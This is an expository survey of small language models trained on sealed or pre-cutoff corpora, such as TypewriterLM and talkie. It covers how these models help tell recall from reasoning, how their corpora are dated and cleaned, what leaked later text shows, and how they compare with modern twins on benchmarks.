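# Small models trained on sealed corpora: what they show about reasoning and recall

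## What recall and reasoning mean, and how a closed training set can tell them apart

A language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to come next. When it answers a question correctly, the answer may have been in its training text, or the model may have worked it out. For the largest models, nobody can usually tell which, because nobody can list everything in the trillions of words they were trained on. Some researchers therefore train much smaller models on a sealed corpus, whose contents are fixed and known, and test them on things it cannot contain.

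### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. It uses a list of 32,000 tokens and has about 7 billion parameters, a small number by current standards.

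In pretraining, the long first stage of learning, the training procedure runs through the corpus and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the model's error at each position. The error is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "seven times eight is fifty-six". The shift may tie "fifty-six" more tightly to those particular words. It may also improve some internal calculation that would help with six times nine. Either change lowers the error on the sentence, so a correct "fifty-six" later is no evidence for one over the other.

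Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions or do a particular task, often using questions paired with good answers. A model can also pick up some tasks from a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user types in, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key or an automatic check.

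A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the questions and answers did not appear in the training text. When they did, researchers call this contamination. Machine learning has long prevented it by strictly separating training data from test data, but Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) observed in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this is no longer practical with trillions of tokens.

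### Recall, reasoning and the distance between them

Recall means answering by reproducing something seen in training, with at most surface changes. Reasoning means answering a case absent from training by applying a procedure that also works on other cases. Some questions can be answered only by recall. For example, one item in MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a reader who has never come across the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot normally derive it.

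Nwadike and colleagues prefer to define reasoning by its process, as a search through intermediate steps in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. Below reasoning they place memorization, which is near-exact reproduction, and a middle state they call comprehension, in which learned associations are enough to produce the answer. This definition separates working a problem through from answering it out of habit, which the corpus-based definition does not. But applying it requires a written record of the steps and some confidence that those steps produced the answer. The corpus-based definition requires only a text and a set of answers, both of which can be inspected, and it leaves open what happens inside the model.

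We can rank test questions by their distance from the training text, using five levels. Suppose a corpus contains this problem and its answer, 26 shillings: "A farmer sells 12 baskets of apples at 3 shillings each and spends 10 shillings on feed. How much money is left?"

| Rung | Test question | Answer | What the corpus already contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical item | The same problem, word for word | 26 | Everything |
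| Paraphrase | "Apples fetch 3 shillings a basket. After selling 12 baskets, a farmer buys feed for 10 shillings. What remains?" | 26 | The story, the numbers and the answer |
| New values | "A farmer sells 17 baskets of apples at 4 shillings each and spends 9 shillings on feed. How much money is left?" | 59 | The template, with other numbers |
| New subject | "A pump sends 14 litres a minute into an empty tank for 6 minutes, and 9 litres leak out. How much water is in the tank?" | 75 | Multiplying and then subtracting, but only in problems about money |
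| New procedure | "Apples fetch 3 shillings a basket. How many baskets must a farmer sell to have 50 shillings left after buying feed for 10?" | 20 | The calculation from baskets to money, but no division and no example of working backwards |

A question's rung depends on the training corpus. Adding a page of pump problems to the corpus would move the tank question down to "new values". For a model trained on the open web, it is often impossible to tell which rung a question belongs on.

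In a large corpus, the lowest two rungs are already hard to tell from the higher ones, because the usual searches look for shared wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the published training text of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that look different from a test item but teach what is needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems from CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, so a corpus can pass the usual cleaning and still teach what is needed to solve a test.

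When nobody can search the corpus, researchers can edit the question instead. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic. A model that reasons should give the same answer when a problem is reworded without changing its meaning, but a model that relies on recall may get it wrong. When a small edit does change the meaning, a reasoning model's answer should change too, while a model that relies on recall will tend to repeat the old one, which in the farmer's problem would be 26 shillings whatever the new numbers.

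In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, eleven models answered 275 problems that had been reworded with the numbers unchanged, and no model's score changed by a statistically significant amount. This limits how much of their performance could come from memorized wording, but they could still have relied on memorized methods, because the structure of each problem stayed the same.

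Tests on the "new values" rung can vary in difficulty. *OMEGA* (2025) describes mathematics problems generated from templates, each with a complexity score. Models train on problems up to a threshold score and are tested on more complex ones from the same template. In the farmer example, this would mean training on one or two sales and testing on a ledger of thirty, a much bigger step than multiplying 17 by 4 after seeing 12 times 3.

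The closest published work to the ladder is *The Generalization Spectrum* by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026). They took 64 programming problems and built test items at increasing distances from each: the same problem in another programming language, the same task in a new story, a different problem from the same family, and an unrelated problem. They then trained a small model on the 64 originals in two ways, by imitation of reference solutions and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever attempts pass the tests. They compared the two versions at a point where each solved about 70% of the originals. When the same task had a new story, the imitation-trained version solved 29%, the same as before training, and the reinforcement-trained version solved 43%. On different problems from the same family, they solved 18% and 32%, compared with 24% before training. A score on familiar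 problems therefore does not predict performance further up the ladder. However, the experiment measures distance only from the 64 problems, and what else the model read in pretraining is unknown. With a sealed corpus, everything the model has read is known.

### The inference and its three premises

The approach works by elimination. If the corpus contains neither the answer to a problem nor a familiar template for solving it, a model that answers correctly must have reasoned. Suppose a corpus has problems about apples and shillings but no mention of pumps, tanks or anything else that fills at a steady rate. If a model trained on it solves forty tank problems with varied numbers, it can't have recalled the answers or filled in a familiar template, so it must have carried the procedure over from the apple and money problems.

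The argument works only if the corpus lacks the item. A list of sources doesn't prove this, because text from after the cutoff can get into an old corpus. For example, a library catalogue may date a whole journal by its first volume, so later volumes get included. The seal must also cover post-training, because a modern model that writes the examples or grades the answers can introduce what the corpus left out.

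Telling recall from reasoning also requires a test that measures what it claims to. One multiple-choice question quoted by Nwadike and colleagues asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and one option is "populated areas". A model can get this right by loosely associating two words, so a question can be new to the model and still involve no procedure. Tests can also understate a model's ability. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and had another model rewrite about two thousand of its questions in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%, so the original scores partly measured familiarity with present-day prose.

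Finally, the model must be large enough for its failures to be informative. Luo and colleagues checked several old-text models for knowledge of events after their cutoffs. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, gave no correct account of any later event, but by the same strict standard it also gave none of the 394 earlier events in the test. Its failure on later events is therefore not evidence that its corpus contains no later text. A small model that fails the tank problem may likewise be unable to multiply reliably in any setting. The lower rungs can serve as a control, because failure on a new subject is informative only if the model succeeds with new values in the old one.

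The importance of each premise varies by experiment. How to interpret a surprising success depends mainly on whether the item is absent from the corpus, while how to interpret a failure depends mainly on the model's size. Both interpretations require a sound test.

### Three kinds of sealed corpus

A corpus can be sealed by date. A dated-corpus model, also called a "history" or "vintage" model, is trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes a model trained on text from before 1931, credits the term "vintage" to the AI researcher Owain Evans. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans imagined models with cutoffs of 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. A model with a 2019 cutoff would allow a fair test of forecasting methods on the pandemic that followed, and one with a 1989 cutoff could try to reinvent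 the web or quantum computing. Evans also wanted something like a conversation with a person from 1700. He accepted that some leakage from later times is unavoidable, if only because later generations chose which old texts to keep.

The most relevant reason to train such models is that they are, as Levine and colleagues put it, "contamination-free by construction". Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1930, though much easier than training a new one, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

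A generated world is a corpus that a program writes from rules and invented facts. The researchers know exactly what the training set leaves out, because they have the full list of what the program could write and choose which parts to withhold. *Facts in Stats* (2025) puts invented facts into templates of artificial text and leaves some pairings of fact and template out of training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters. A model trained on APPL may be tested on APPL again, on the same letters rearranged as PALP, or on APPY, which contains a new letter.

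The remaining kind of closed training set is a deliberately small amount of ordinary language, such as as many words as a child hears while growing up, or simple stories in a young child's vocabulary. People can search it thoroughly, so they can easily establish what is absent from it. But a model trained on so little text is weak, and its failures have many possible causes.

Old text is most useful at the top of the ladder, because it lacks whole subjects, such as computer programming. Generated worlds allow precise tests of new values and new subjects, though success with strings of letters may not carry over to ordinary language.

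### Procedures also come from text

One objection to these definitions is that recall and reasoning are not opposites. A child learns long division from a teacher, and a model learns it from text. If applying a learned procedure counts as recalling it, then everything below the top rung is a kind of recall. The factual part of this objection, that models learn procedures from text, has some support. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models as absorbing content and the abilities to manipulate it at the same time. Ruis and colleagues studied how two large models answered arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, and traced the answers largely to documents that demonstrate methods.

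The objection is right about where procedures come from, but reasoning as defined here requires only a procedure that works on cases absent from training, not one the model invented. A schoolchild who divides 391 by 17 for the first time is reasoning in this sense, even if a teacher supplied the method. The ladder measures how different a case can be from the training examples before the procedure stops working. The procedure's origin matters only on the top rung, where the training text does not contain the procedure.

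A harder version of the objection concerns quantity. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school-mathematics questions of a certain type with one that has seen ten thousand. The first model may still have to work out the next question, while the second may need little more than habit, yet both questions are on the "new values" rung. An experimenter therefore has to report coverage, meaning what share of the possible cases appears in training and how widely those cases are spread, and then test the same model one rung higher.

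Spiesberger and colleagues did something close to this. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the other half as well. Its accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat. They call this pattern shallow generalization, and on the ladder it is a gain at "new values" but not at "new subject". The comparison is weak, though, because the model started near chance on the detective puzzles, so a real but modest gain in ability might not have shown.

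The boundary below "new procedure" is the hardest to draw. A model without division could still find the farmer's 20 baskets by trying 18, then 19, then 20 in the forward calculation it already has. Whether that counts as a new procedure depends on whether the corpus shows someone solving a problem by trial. Whoever generated a synthetic corpus can find out by checking the rules that produced it. It would be rash to rule out such an example in TypewriterLM's corpus, which has 54 billion tokens of old books, because arithmetic books of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries taught the rule of false position, which starts from a guess and corrects it.

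## How dated corpora are built and how well they keep later text out

The old books in TypewriterLM's corpus went through libraries, scanners and transcription software, and later text can get in at each stage. Most of the work of building a dated-corpus model goes into keeping that text out.

### The models and their cutoffs

Most historical models use English text from before 1931. Publishing practice and copyright law make this text unusually easy to obtain, as Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronologic*, a benchmark of how well models represent the past. Levine and colleagues ended talkie-1930's corpus with 1930 because everything published by then is out of copyright in the United States. Luo and colleagues stopped at 1913, the last full year before the First World War. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.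 The method has also spread beyond English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

Economists train similar models with recent cutoffs so that they can backtest them, which means comparing their forecasts for past dates with what happened. A backtest overstates forecasting skill if the model's training text covers the outcome, a problem called lookahead bias. To avoid it, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained models on text up to 1999, then continued training year by year and saved a version for each year to 2024. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, did the same from 2013 with far more text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained each of their twelve yearly models from scratch.

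| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | English text from before 1900 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | London texts, 1800 to 1875 |
| ChronoGPT (He and colleagues) | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | 124 million; 1.5 billion in a later version | 7 billion tokens to 1999, then 65 billion more |
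| Models of Kelly and colleagues | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 | Up to 4 billion | Up to 1 trillion tokens |
| DatedGPT | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens each |

Yan and colleagues also measured the bias by having their models label news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, then comparing the labels with the next day's return. When a model's training text ended before the headline's year, a rise of one standard deviation in its signal went with a return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. For the 2024 version, trained on text from all those years, the figure was 33.0 basis points. Earlier, He and colleagues had judged the bias modest because a portfolio based on one of their models did about as well as one based on Llama 3.1, a modern model more than fifty times its size. Yan and colleagues compared versions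 of the same model, which isolates the bias better.

A cheaper alternative is to adapt a modern model. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested this approach in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 to continue, and a second model estimated the date of each continuation from its style. The estimates peaked in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included twenty examples of period prose. Further training on period passages gave a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, a convincing style. But when expert readers tried to pick the authentic passage out of four, they chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the retrained model's passage 30% of the time. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 also matched the period's style, at a computing cost of about $1,440, but its prose was less coherent.

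### Choosing, dating and cleaning the text

Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Institutional Books, a collection of digitized books from Harvard's libraries. The rest includes parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and London trial records. talkie's corpus also has newspapers, patents and case law.

The builders then need a date for each document, and some kinds of date are safer than others. Yan and colleagues sort web pages by the year in which a crawler, a program that copies pages from the web, collected them. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s but not in 2016, so any error makes the text older than its label. Library catalogues can err in the other direction. The date that Institutional Books gives for a journal or series may be that of its first volume, so later volumes can be newer than their label.

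Even a correctly dated book may contain later text, such as a new foreword, an editor's footnote or a library stamp. TimeCapsuleLLM still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete ownership stamps, donor notes, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that checks n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) for anachronisms and filters out whole documents. Such a classifier probably catches a misdated modern book more easily than one modern footnote in three hundred old pages.

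Transcription can also add later text. Traditional optical character recognition, which turns page images into text, makes many errors on old print, and those errors slow a model's learning. Modern vision-language models, which generate text from images, are more accurate. But Levine and colleagues found that these models tend to insert modern facts into the transcribed pages, so they used the older software for talkie and are developing their own transcription system.

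The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is also trained. Luo and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. Because they ran it only on their own corpus, a word like "television" should not get its own token. This precaution probably matters less than the others, since the model can't learn anything from a token that never appears in its training text.

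### Post-training without modern answers

Developers normally post-train a model on answers written by present-day people or modern models, which bring in knowledge from after the corpus's cutoff date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) formally requires that a valid test item be absent from both the pretraining text and the instruction data.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then had talkie respond to artificial prompts, used the modern model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the responses, and trained talkie towards those the judge preferred. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus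 4.6. After the judged stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the list format of web articles. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from modern models makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

Luo and colleagues instead used a rule that a program can check. Each response comes from a passage in the corpus, and every word of the response must appear either in that passage or on a short list of function words, such as "the" and common pronouns. Any number must appear in the passage. If the passage reports that a steamer left Liverpool on Tuesday with 300 emigrants, "The steamer left on Tuesday" passes, but "The ship left on Tuesday" fails because "ship" isn't in the passage.

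The rule restricts vocabulary and only indirectly restricts ideas. A writer who knew the theory of relativity could state part of it using words from a passage that contained "light", "speed", "same" and "observer". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 responses, which human reviewers then checked for later knowledge. After training on those examples, TypewriterLM's base model wrote the questions for a larger set of 287,860 pairs.

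Yan and colleagues applied the same vocabulary rule to each year's web pages, while Kelly and colleagues took modern instruction sets and removed examples that mention events after the cutoff. That filter kept 49,772 of the 50,000 examples in one set of school-mathematics problems. This may be good enough for a stock forecast. But these instruction-tuned models were trained on modern problems in mathematics and code, so their scores on such problems are weak evidence of what they could work out from older text.

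### Leaks that got through

When a user asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, dated his presidency from 1933 and listed several New Deal laws. A well-informed reader in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York, but not the names of laws that Congress had not yet passed. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering of the corpus. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

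Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to probable sources in long-running series. The model correctly said that Czecho-Slovakia was founded in 1918, and the matching text is in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An early version explained the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The passage they found also refers to fair-housing law, which Congress passed in 1968, so the 1913 corpus held text at least 55 years too late. They have not found the source of a third leak, in which the model correctly said that the International Labour Organization was founded in 1919.

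### Measuring surprise at later events

Nobody can read through a corpus of this size, so builders also look for signs of later text in the model's behaviour. One such sign is surprisingness, which measures how improbable the model finds a text, in bits per byte (BPB):

BPB = −(ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₙ) / (ln 2 × B)

P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens in order, B is the text's length in bytes, and ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. In plain English text, one character takes one byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison of models that split text differently.

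The sentence "Men land on the Moon." is 21 bytes long. Suppose a model trained on old books gives the sentence's six tokens (five words and a full stop) probabilities of 1/1024, 1/128, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4096 and 1/2, which correspond to 10, 7, 2, 1, 12 and 1 bits. The total is 33 bits, or 1.57 bits per byte. If a modern model differs only in giving "Moon" a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits, its total is 23 bits, or 1.10 bits per byte.

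Levine and colleagues computed surprisingness for nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged it by decade. The average rose after talkie's cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues built a similar test, HISTORY-EVENT, from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. Llama 3.1's surprisingness stayed roughly flat over the same decades, so the later descriptions are not simply harder to predict. For the historical models, surprisingness began to rise shortly before the cutoff, probably because people keep writing about an event for years and a corpus that ends soon after the event contains little of that writing.

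However, an average over hundreds of events can hide a few leaks. For example, talkie's surprisingness rises by 41% after its cutoff, one of the larger increases in the comparison, yet the model can list New Deal laws, which were passed after that cutoff.

### Asking about the events directly

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked each model whether it knew of an event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year, then kept only the 1,744 that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, answered correctly. The same model graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard requires the right year and some correct information beyond the description in the question. The relaxed standard requires only the extra information.

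| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, post-trained | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained on the larger set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
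| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, and talkie's 0.9% is nine out of 1,025. Some of talkie's nine may be lucky guesses, because one correct detail is enough to meet the relaxed standard. The test can also miss a leak. In an earlier run, talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, but the reported run has no strict success after the cutoff.

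As with TimeCapsuleLLM, a low score after the cutoff means little if the model also recalls little from before it. For a rough calculation, suppose leaked volumes cover 20 later events as thoroughly as the corpus covers earlier ones, and the model recalls each event independently at its usual rate. Post-trained talkie, which recalls 34.5% of earlier events, would miss all 20 with probability 0.655²⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. For GPT-1900, which recalls 5.6%, the probability is 0.944²⁰, or about 32%, and for TypewriterLM's base model it is about 83%. The test is weaker than even these figures suggest, since a leaked volume is likely to mention an event only once or twice.

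The check that He and colleagues ran has the same weakness. They had their models fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No model named a new president elected after its cutoff, so they concluded that there was no evidence of leakage. But the 1999 model answered "Roosevelt" for the 1992 election, which Bill Clinton won, so its failure to name later presidents is weak evidence that its corpus contained no later text. The 2020 model correctly answered "Trump" for 2024, but it gave the same name for 2016 and 2020, so it was apparently just repeating a recent president.

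### How far construction guarantees a clean corpus

Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction". This is true in the narrow sense that no genuine page from before 1931 contains the questions in today's benchmarks, because nobody had written them yet. But documented leaks show that later text did get into the corpus. A cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on the documents and the cleaning of their pages. Kelly and colleagues also describe their models as free of leakage by construction. For pretraining, their claim is easier to accept, because text can't be newer than the date a crawler collected it, while a library catalogue may not set such a limit.

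Leaked later text affects some tests more than others. A single leaked sentence can supply the answer to a forecast or a question about a dated event, and one paragraph from a later textbook might state the scientific discovery that a test asks a model to make. Tests that require a model to apply a procedure to many varied cases are much safer. A leaked *House Journal* won't help a model solve forty problems about pumps and tanks. A volume from after 1968 may well mention computers, but a model would need examples of code to learn a programming language from it.

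Post-training is more likely to affect studies of attitudes. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk with either talkie or a modern model, and measured how much this changed their view that people used to be more moral. A stray fact about 1936 would hardly affect that experiment, but Claude's role in shaping how talkie converses might. Yakura and colleagues therefore require that the boundary hold for the whole system that participants use, including its prompts and safety components. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values are hard to detect, because someone has to elicit specific answers and judge them.

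For many experiments, it is enough to show that the corpus contains nothing that would give away the particular test, and a search can often establish that. Luo and colleagues have published TypewriterLM's corpus, so anyone can search it. Levine and colleagues released talkie in April 2026 without its training text, so outsiders could not search that text at the time.

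## Dated models and their modern twins on general tests

Dated-corpus models score below modern ones on most standard tests. The reason is hard to identify because the two usually differ in size, design and training budget as well as in training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford therefore built a second model to compare with talkie, keeping everything but the training text as similar as they could.

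### The twin design

A modern twin has the same architecture as the dated model and is trained with the same amount of computation, but on present-day web text. Levine and colleagues trained talkie's twin, which also has 13 billion parameters, on FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web pages.

As a rough rule, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For talkie that gives 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²² operations. The twin has the same number of parameters, so the same amount of computation trains it on the same number of tokens, about 260 billion, of web text.

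Since the twins share the same size, design and budget, any gap between them must come from their training text, apart from chance variation between training runs. Web pages include events and inventions later than 1930, cover everyday subjects that books, patents and case law mostly leave out, and use prose closer to that of modern tests. They may also contain the tests themselves. Old books come with transcription errors, and a misread word tends to break into several tokens, so 260 billion tokens of scanned print probably hold fewer words than 260 billion tokens of web pages. The comparison measures the combined effect of these differences and can't separate them. A gap also doesn't show that one twin reasons better, since missing facts or unfamiliar wording would lower a score too.

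Most comparisons are less closely matched than this one. *Wieszcz-XIX* compares its historical Polish models with two modern ones, and the stronger of these, Bielik-1.5B-v3, is adapted from the multilingual model Qwen2.5. It differs from the historical models in training text, training history and design. The comparison does exclude instruction-trained models, which would have added another difference.

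### talkie against its twin

Levine and colleagues grouped their tests into language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. They found that talkie and its twin performed similarly on the first two, but talkie did clearly worse on knowledge.

The near-tie is the more informative result. The twin's web training data may have included some of the test questions, while talkie's almost certainly did not. If the twin owed much of its score in language understanding or numeracy to recalled test items, it should have been well ahead, especially since talkie was also trained on badly transcribed pages. So contamination probably explains little of the twin's scores on these tests. However, Levine and colleagues report averages for whole groups of tests, which can hide one contaminated test among several clean ones.

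Nearly all modern models learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote, so a finding about "language models" may really be a finding about web text. Comparing the twins suggests that models of this size don't need the web to learn basic language understanding and numeracy. The numeracy result is not very surprising, as old print is full of school arithmetic, price lists and account books. A tie on numeracy shows that both kinds of text can teach the skill, but not how well either model could apply it to increasingly unfamiliar problems.

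The knowledge gap between the old-text model and its web twin shrank by roughly half when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would be anachronistic in 1930. To see how removing questions can narrow the gap, suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, 30 of them about later matters, and the web twin gets 60% of both kinds right. The old-text model gets 50% of the 70 older questions right and 27% of the others, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It then trails its twin by 17 points on the full test and by 10 points on the older questions alone.

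Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and the mix of subjects in the old text contribute to the remaining half of the gap. Filtering may also miss some anachronisms, such as a question that asks how many chromosomes a human cell has. The question looks safe because biologists knew about chromosomes well before 1930, but books of the 1920s often gave the number as 48, and the modern count of 46 dates from 1956. An old-text model that had learned its biology well would get this question wrong.

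### What the standard benchmarks ask for

TypewriterLM has no modern twin. Luo and colleagues compared it with other historical models and, as reference points, two modern ones. These were GPT-2 XL, a 1.55-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the much stronger Qwen3-4B. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks. One of these, ARC, pairs a grade-school science question with each possible answer in turn, and the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice.

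Nearly every ARC question requires both knowledge and inference. In one well-known item, the reader must choose which palms will warm up fastest when rubbed together: dry, wet, oily or covered in lotion. The reader has to know that friction produces heat and that liquids reduce friction, and then combine the two facts. Both were in print long before 1913, but other grade-school science questions depend on later discoveries. ARC's Challenge set, unlike its Easy set, contains only questions that simple methods based on text search and word association got wrong. This makes the Challenge set harder to answer by association but doesn't reduce the knowledge required.

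HellaSwag's everyday scenes require familiarity with how people cook, wash dogs or repair bicycles, and with how people write about these activities. They rarely require more than one step of inference.

| Model (all before post-training) | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
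| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on each of the three benchmarks. Accuracy generally rises with size among the historical models, but Mr. Chatterbox, a 0.34-billion-parameter model trained on Victorian texts, beat the larger TimeCapsuleLLM on all three. Matching a 1.55-billion-parameter web model on HellaSwag takes a historical model with 13 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues conclude from this that it is hard to build a competitive model from historical data alone.

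They also note that TypewriterLM does about as well as GPT-2 XL on ARC-Challenge, and take this as a sign of nontrivial reasoning ability. The evidence for that is thin. With 1,172 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.3 percentage points, so TypewriterLM's 27.9% is only a little over two standard errors above guessing. GPT-2 XL does hardly better, so the two scores are similar mostly because the test is too hard for both models. ARC-Easy is better evidence, because TypewriterLM scores 18 points above guessing on it. It also scores 7.5 points below GPT-2 XL, and nobody can say how much of that gap comes from missing facts.

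Open-ended tests also depend on recent knowledge. Luo and colleagues used a classifier to select prompts that a model trained only on text up to 1913 could plausibly answer. It kept 376 of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, which compares models' replies to everyday requests, and 263 of the 541 in IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions. More than half of each test was therefore unsuitable for such a model, even though IFEval is meant to measure only instruction following.

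### Rewriting HellaSwag in period prose

Filtering by topic removes questions about things missing from the model's training data, but a question about a timeless subject may still be worded in a way that no one would have used in 1913. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag to separate the effect of unfamiliar topics from the effect of modern wording.

They started from its 10,042 validation questions and used keywords to remove those that needed knowledge or cultural context from after 1800. This left 5,362 scenes about subjects such as cooking, animal care, fishing and family life. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite these scenes in period prose and set them before 1800, keeping the subject and difficulty the same. "Baking cookies", for example, might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The rewritten set has 2,048 questions.

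| Model | Original | Filtered by topic | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Filtering by topic changed the scores very little. Only talkie's score changed by a statistically significant amount, 1.4 points. TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, got about 36.0% of the 4,680 removed questions right, calculated from the published scores, against 36.2% of those kept. It did about as well on scenes that supposedly needed modern knowledge as on the rest. Either the filter's keywords caught many questions that didn't need that knowledge, or the model chose endings for reasons that had little to do with the topic.

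Rewriting the questions had a much larger effect. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained nearly 4 points, while GPT-2 XL lost 7 and Qwen3-4B lost 12. The small rise for talkie was not significant. The columns cover different numbers of questions, but Luo and colleagues tested the significance of rewriting on the same 2,048 questions in both forms.

Rewriting the test had a more striking effect on comparisons between models than on any one score. Qwen3-4B led TypewriterLM by 30 points on the original test and by 14 on the rewritten one. GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM fell from about 13 points to 1. talkie and GPT-2 XL were nearly tied on the original questions, but talkie led by 11 points on the rewritten ones.

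Claude may have damaged some questions by rewriting them, since a rewrite can blur the clue that makes one ending better than another, and modern models are not very good at period prose. Such damage should lower every model's score, but the two weakest historical models improved, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. If it explains part of the modern models' losses, the historical models gained more from familiar wording than the table shows.

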